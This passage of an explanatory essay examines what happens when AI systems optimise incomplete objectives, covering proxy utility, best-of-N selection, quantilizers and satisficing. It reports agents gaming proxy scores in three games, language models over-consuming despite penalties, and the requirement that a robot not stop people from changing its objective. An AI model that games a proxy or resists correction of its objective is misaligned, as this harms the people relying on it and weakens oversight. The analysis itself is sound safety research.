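If the owner locks most things away, so that *b* can't fall below 1, the robot finishes at *a* = 3 with a utility of −0.63, which is better than at the start. The harm also depends on the trade-off getting worse as the robot continues. If utility were *a* + *b*, each unit of tidiness gained would make up for the unit of condition lost. The theorem also assumes unlimited time. A weak optimiser may never get near the limit it describes, and a robot whose battery dies at *a* = 3 leaves the owner better off than at the start.

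Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content-recommendation website whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement and the other two fall to zero, utility is at most 14.1. The researchers tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimising each pair eventually left utility lower than at the start.

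### Freezing the rest, or changing the objective

One remedy in the paper is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in score is then a real gain. But this can leave the robot little room to improve. In the hall, a robot that starts at *a* = 0 and *b* = 4 can't improve anything, because careful handling already takes up all the time. The robot also has to preserve attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

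Their other remedy is for a person to watch the robot and change its objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this gains nothing, because the robot might do enormous damage for a tiny improvement in its score before anyone reacted, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps raise an included one. The person should then include in the proxy the attributes with the greatest *sensitivity*, the extra utility from each unit of limited resources.

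At the start, a small improvement in tidiness is worth 16 times as much as the same improvement in the belongings. The owner should reward tidiness until a small improvement in either is worth the same, at *a* = *b* = 2, and then stop the robot. If the robot adds one unit of tidiness a minute and the owner doesn't check on it for ten minutes, *b* falls to −6 and utility to −64. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective.

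Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others fixed. However, this requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

### A rare answer with a high score

Language models offer a simpler case, because the system only has to choose among answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model can write three answers to a prompt. An imperfect program scores them:

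| Answer | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the first answer above the second, so it looks useful on ordinary answers. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will return the third, which is the worst.

In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes *N* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is the third answer is 1 − 0.98ᴺ, which gives these results:

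| Answers written | Chance of returning the third | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

As in the hall, optimising an incomplete objective helps up to a point and then does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that the same failure can arise when developers train a model, select among its outputs or revise its prompts. Where the scoring error occurs affects which behaviour each method favours, so a safeguard that works for one method may not work for another.

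### The case for optimising all the same

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that when the objective is complete, better optimisation is better for the person. A defender of optimising can therefore argue that the fault lies in the objective, and that an agent which stops short of fully optimising it gives up real benefits to make up for someone else's mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose one repair, which is to make the objective account for what the community condemns, though they regard misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem and not just a result of poor engineering.

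Another repair is to have the robot allow for the possibility that the objective is incomplete. Suppose the robot in the hall gives a probability of only 0.1 to the owner caring about *b* at all. It then maximises

−2^(−*a*) − 0.1 × 2^(−*b*)

and stops at about *a* = 3.7 and *b* = 0.3. If the owner does care, their utility is about −0.87, still better than the −1.06 they started with. The robot is maximising without restraint, but a slight doubt is enough to keep it away from the extremes.

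This only works for possibilities to which the robot assigns enough probability. At a probability of 0.001, it would continue to about *a* = 7 and *b* = −3, for a utility of −7.9. At zero, it would go as far as it could. It also helps that the doubt is one-sided, since the owner either values the belongings or is indifferent to them. In the lava example from inverse reward design, the doubt was two-sided, so the robot had to plan for the worst case instead of the average.

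*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-*N* selection by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score before choosing the highest. If the penalty were 0.1 for the rare third answer and 0.01 for the other two, the third would score 0.54, the first 0.61 and the second 0.47, so the system would return the first answer. The method needs an estimate of uncertainty that is large for unusual answers and small for typical ones. It would also penalise an answer that was unusual because it was very good.

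A more theoretical argument is that an agent has to act as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) examines an argument of this kind about advanced AI and claims that it fails. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the agent should maximise some utility function, not that it should maximise the incomplete one somebody wrote down.

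### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a careful human cleaner might take. It ranks these by the objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the cleaner would choose it. With *q* = 1, it imitates the cleaner. As *q* approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action the cleaner would ever take.

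Let *γ*(*x*) be the probability of action *x* under the trusted distribution and *P*(*x*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of *q*, so dividing by *q* makes them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

*P*(*x*) ≤ *γ*(*x*)/*q*

Now let *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 be a hidden cost that the objective leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*x*) and adding over all actions gives

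Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*x*)*h*(*x*)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose *q* = 0.1 and the only hidden cost comes from a disastrous action, with a cost of 100, that the cleaner takes once in 10,000 actions under the trusted distribution. The expected cost is then 0.01 for the trusted distribution and at most 0.1 for the quantilizer, which may take the disastrous action once in 1,000 actions if it scores well. A maximiser would take it every time if it had the highest score, for an expected cost of 100.

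The proof makes no assumption about what the hidden cost is, so it holds even if nobody knows what the objective omits. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep hidden costs low in this sense. Any strategy with a higher probability for some action would break the bound if all the hidden cost came from that action, so the agent does best by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the bound allows.

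In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 returns the third answer 4 percent of the time and has an average acceptability of 0.88, better than any best-of-*N* result in the table. With *q* = 0.1 the average falls to 0.80, and with *q* = 0.02 the quantilizer always returns the third answer.

### What the trusted distribution has to be like

The trusted distribution must already be safe, because the bound is its average damage divided by *q*. If the cleaner does damage worth 5 on average, the bound for *q* = 0.1 is 50. The distribution must also include good actions often enough. A plan that people would think of once in a million tries is very unlikely to be chosen unless *q* is tiny, and a tiny *q* makes the bound too high to be much use.

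The hidden part of the objective must also be one that can only do harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the good the hidden part can do is limited but the harm is not. When the harm is limited but the good is not, either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee. When neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee. Suppose the best action scores 10, the cleaner's average action scores 6, and the cleaner's average hidden loss is at most 1. Imitation then guarantees an average of at least 5. If no hidden loss can exceed 2, maximising guarantees at least 8, so the robot should maximise. If a hidden loss could be as large as 50, maximising would guarantee only −40.

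MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. With *q* = 0.1, each action can be ten times as likely as before, so a particular sequence of six actions can be a million times as likely. This matters little if each action does its own damage, but a great deal if the actions are dangerous only in combination, as when a robot props open one door after another until the dog gets out.

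Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, with human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a car had to climb a hill to the finish but earned points for being further to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned points for leaning. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. In all three, an agent trained to maximise points got a high score but did badly at the intended task, and the quantilizers did better at it.

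Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave them a guarantee. The experiments are therefore better evidence against maximising a bad proxy than for using quantilizers. They also used hundreds or thousands of recorded games, and most household jobs have no such record.

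### Which adequate solution?

Satisficing, which accepts any plan that reaches a minimum score, never rules out the optimiser's choice, because the plan with the highest score meets any minimum that some plan can meet. If the owner asked for a tidiness of at least 2, the robot could finish at *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, the best state in the table, but it could also finish at *a* = 14 and *b* = −10.

*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's aspiration level as a function that equals 1 above the level and 0 otherwise. An agent guided only by this function would value the two states equally. Something else has to choose between them, and if nobody has specified what, the owner still has an incomplete objective that somebody must complete. An upper limit doesn't solve this problem either. A rule that tidiness must be between 2 and 3 excludes *a* = 14 but allows *a* = 2 and *b* =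 −10, where the robot has wrecked the furniture for no gain.

A limited target can also lead to excessive effort. If a robot with an unreliable gripper is designed to maximise the probability of having three pieces of trash, it can always raise that probability by picking up another. MIRI mentions a related objection, that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if the people it imitates would hardly ever hand their decisions over to a maximiser.

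Simon's satisficer takes the first adequate plan it finds. If it finds ordinary plans first, it will normally stop before it reaches a strange one.

This reply is right if the agent draws plans from the trusted distribution and stops at the first one that meets the threshold. The agent then behaves like a quantilizer whose *q* is the share of trusted plans that meet the threshold. If a tenth of the cleaner's plans are adequate, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times the cleaner's. In the example of the three answers, a threshold of 0.6 accepts the first and third, which make up 51 percent of what the model writes. An agent that stops at the first acceptable answer returns the third only 4 percent of the time.

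With a threshold of 0.63, only the third answer is acceptable, and the agent draws an average of 50 times before getting it. An agent that started its search with the highest-scoring answer would return the third under either threshold. So the protection comes from the order of search and from a threshold that ordinary plans can meet, and the term "satisficer" doesn't specify either.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) treat the choice left open by an incomplete objective as an advantage. Their agent plans to achieve stated values on several criteria on average, such as three pieces of trash and 60 m of travel, without maximising any of them. Many plans usually meet these targets, so designers can add safety criteria to choose among them. This is a good use of the freedom, although someone still has to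 think of the criteria. Because the targets apply only to averages, they also permit a plan with equal chances of no trash and six pieces.

### Experiments with satisficing agents

Researchers have tested how satisficing agents behave when they have to learn what each action is worth. Under a rule called *Risk-sensitive Satisficing*, an agent values each action by

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

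and takes the action with the highest value. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes the aim as finding an action above the aspiration level and then giving up further exploration.

Suppose an agent has correctly estimated the average rewards of two actions as 0.6 and 0.4. With an aspiration level of 0.5, only the first action has a positive value, so the agent settles on it. With a level of 0.8, both values are negative, and the less often the agent has tried an action, the closer its value is to zero. The agent therefore keeps switching and ends up spending a third of its trials on the worse action. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) likewise finds that exploration doesn't settle when the level is too high, and examines the effect of adjusting the level from observations. With a level of 0.3, both actions are adequate, and the agent's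 choice depends on its history. If it happened to have tried the worse action more than three times as often as the better one, it would stay with the worse one.

These agents follow a satisficing rule because somebody programmed it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would keep to a target they were given. In one of its four tasks, a level drifts down by 1 per step on average, and the model can raise it by consuming something. The model earns 1 point per unit consumed, but if the level is more than 10 away from the target, it loses 10 points for each unit of that distance. The models received each reward separately, along with the full history. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten runs of 100 steps per task.

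In some runs the models succeeded throughout. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted, sometimes consuming more and more even though the penalties far outweighed the gains. In tasks with two objectives, they often pursued only one.

A real maximiser would have done what the researchers wanted, because those actions also earned the highest reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may instead have been copying their own earlier actions. The results show that stating a target doesn't guarantee that a model will stop there, but they don't show that maximising is dangerous. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers identified the patterns by reading logs, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models fail.

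In a shared fishery, by contrast, an agent that was good at maximising its long-term catch would hold back even without a satisficing rule. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) simulated groups of agents harvesting fish over 12 months, with every agent in a group running on the same language model. When the first harvest took more than 70 percent of the stock, as with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and the Llama and Qwen models, the fishery typically collapsed within two months. When it took less than 50 percent, as with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the fish lasted all year.

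*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) combines the two approaches in a method called SITAlign, which maximises one score while keeping others above a threshold. The researchers scored a model's answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the researchers saw little need to push the score higher. SITAlign did 22.3 percent better on helpfulness than a method that maximises a weighted combination of scores, but worse on harmlessness. Helpfulness was measured by how often GPT-4 rated a method's answers at least as good as a baseline's. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers less helpful and, beyond a point, hardly any safer.

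This is a good argument against maximising every listed requirement. It applies less to requirements that nobody listed, because SITAlign still maximises its main score and a plan can meet every stated threshold while ruining something else. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

### Results that would favour each side

None of these experiments gives the same incomplete objective to agents that differ only in how they choose. A fair test would compare a plain maximiser, a maximiser that allows for doubt about the objective, a quantilizer and an agent that takes the first adequate plan. The researchers would hide a list of omitted requirements from all four, score each agent on those requirements and on usefulness, and repeat the test with increasing amounts of search.

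If the doubting maximiser met the hidden requirements as well as the others did and was more useful, even with a great deal of search, that would favour repairing the objective and optimising it. If its failures grew with search while the quantilizer's stayed within the bound, that would favour stopping short of full optimisation. The satisficing agent would need two trials, one that searched ordinary plans first and one that searched the highest-scoring plans first. If it was safe only in the first, designers should focus more on the order of search than on the threshold.

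Some of the hidden requirements would have to be ones the doubting maximiser's designers had not thought of, because a list they wrote themselves would mostly contain things they had already told it to doubt. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) suggests one source of such requirements, warning that a language model that protects living things in an obvious dilemma may still destroy poorly understood ecosystems when told to treat one metric as the sole objective.
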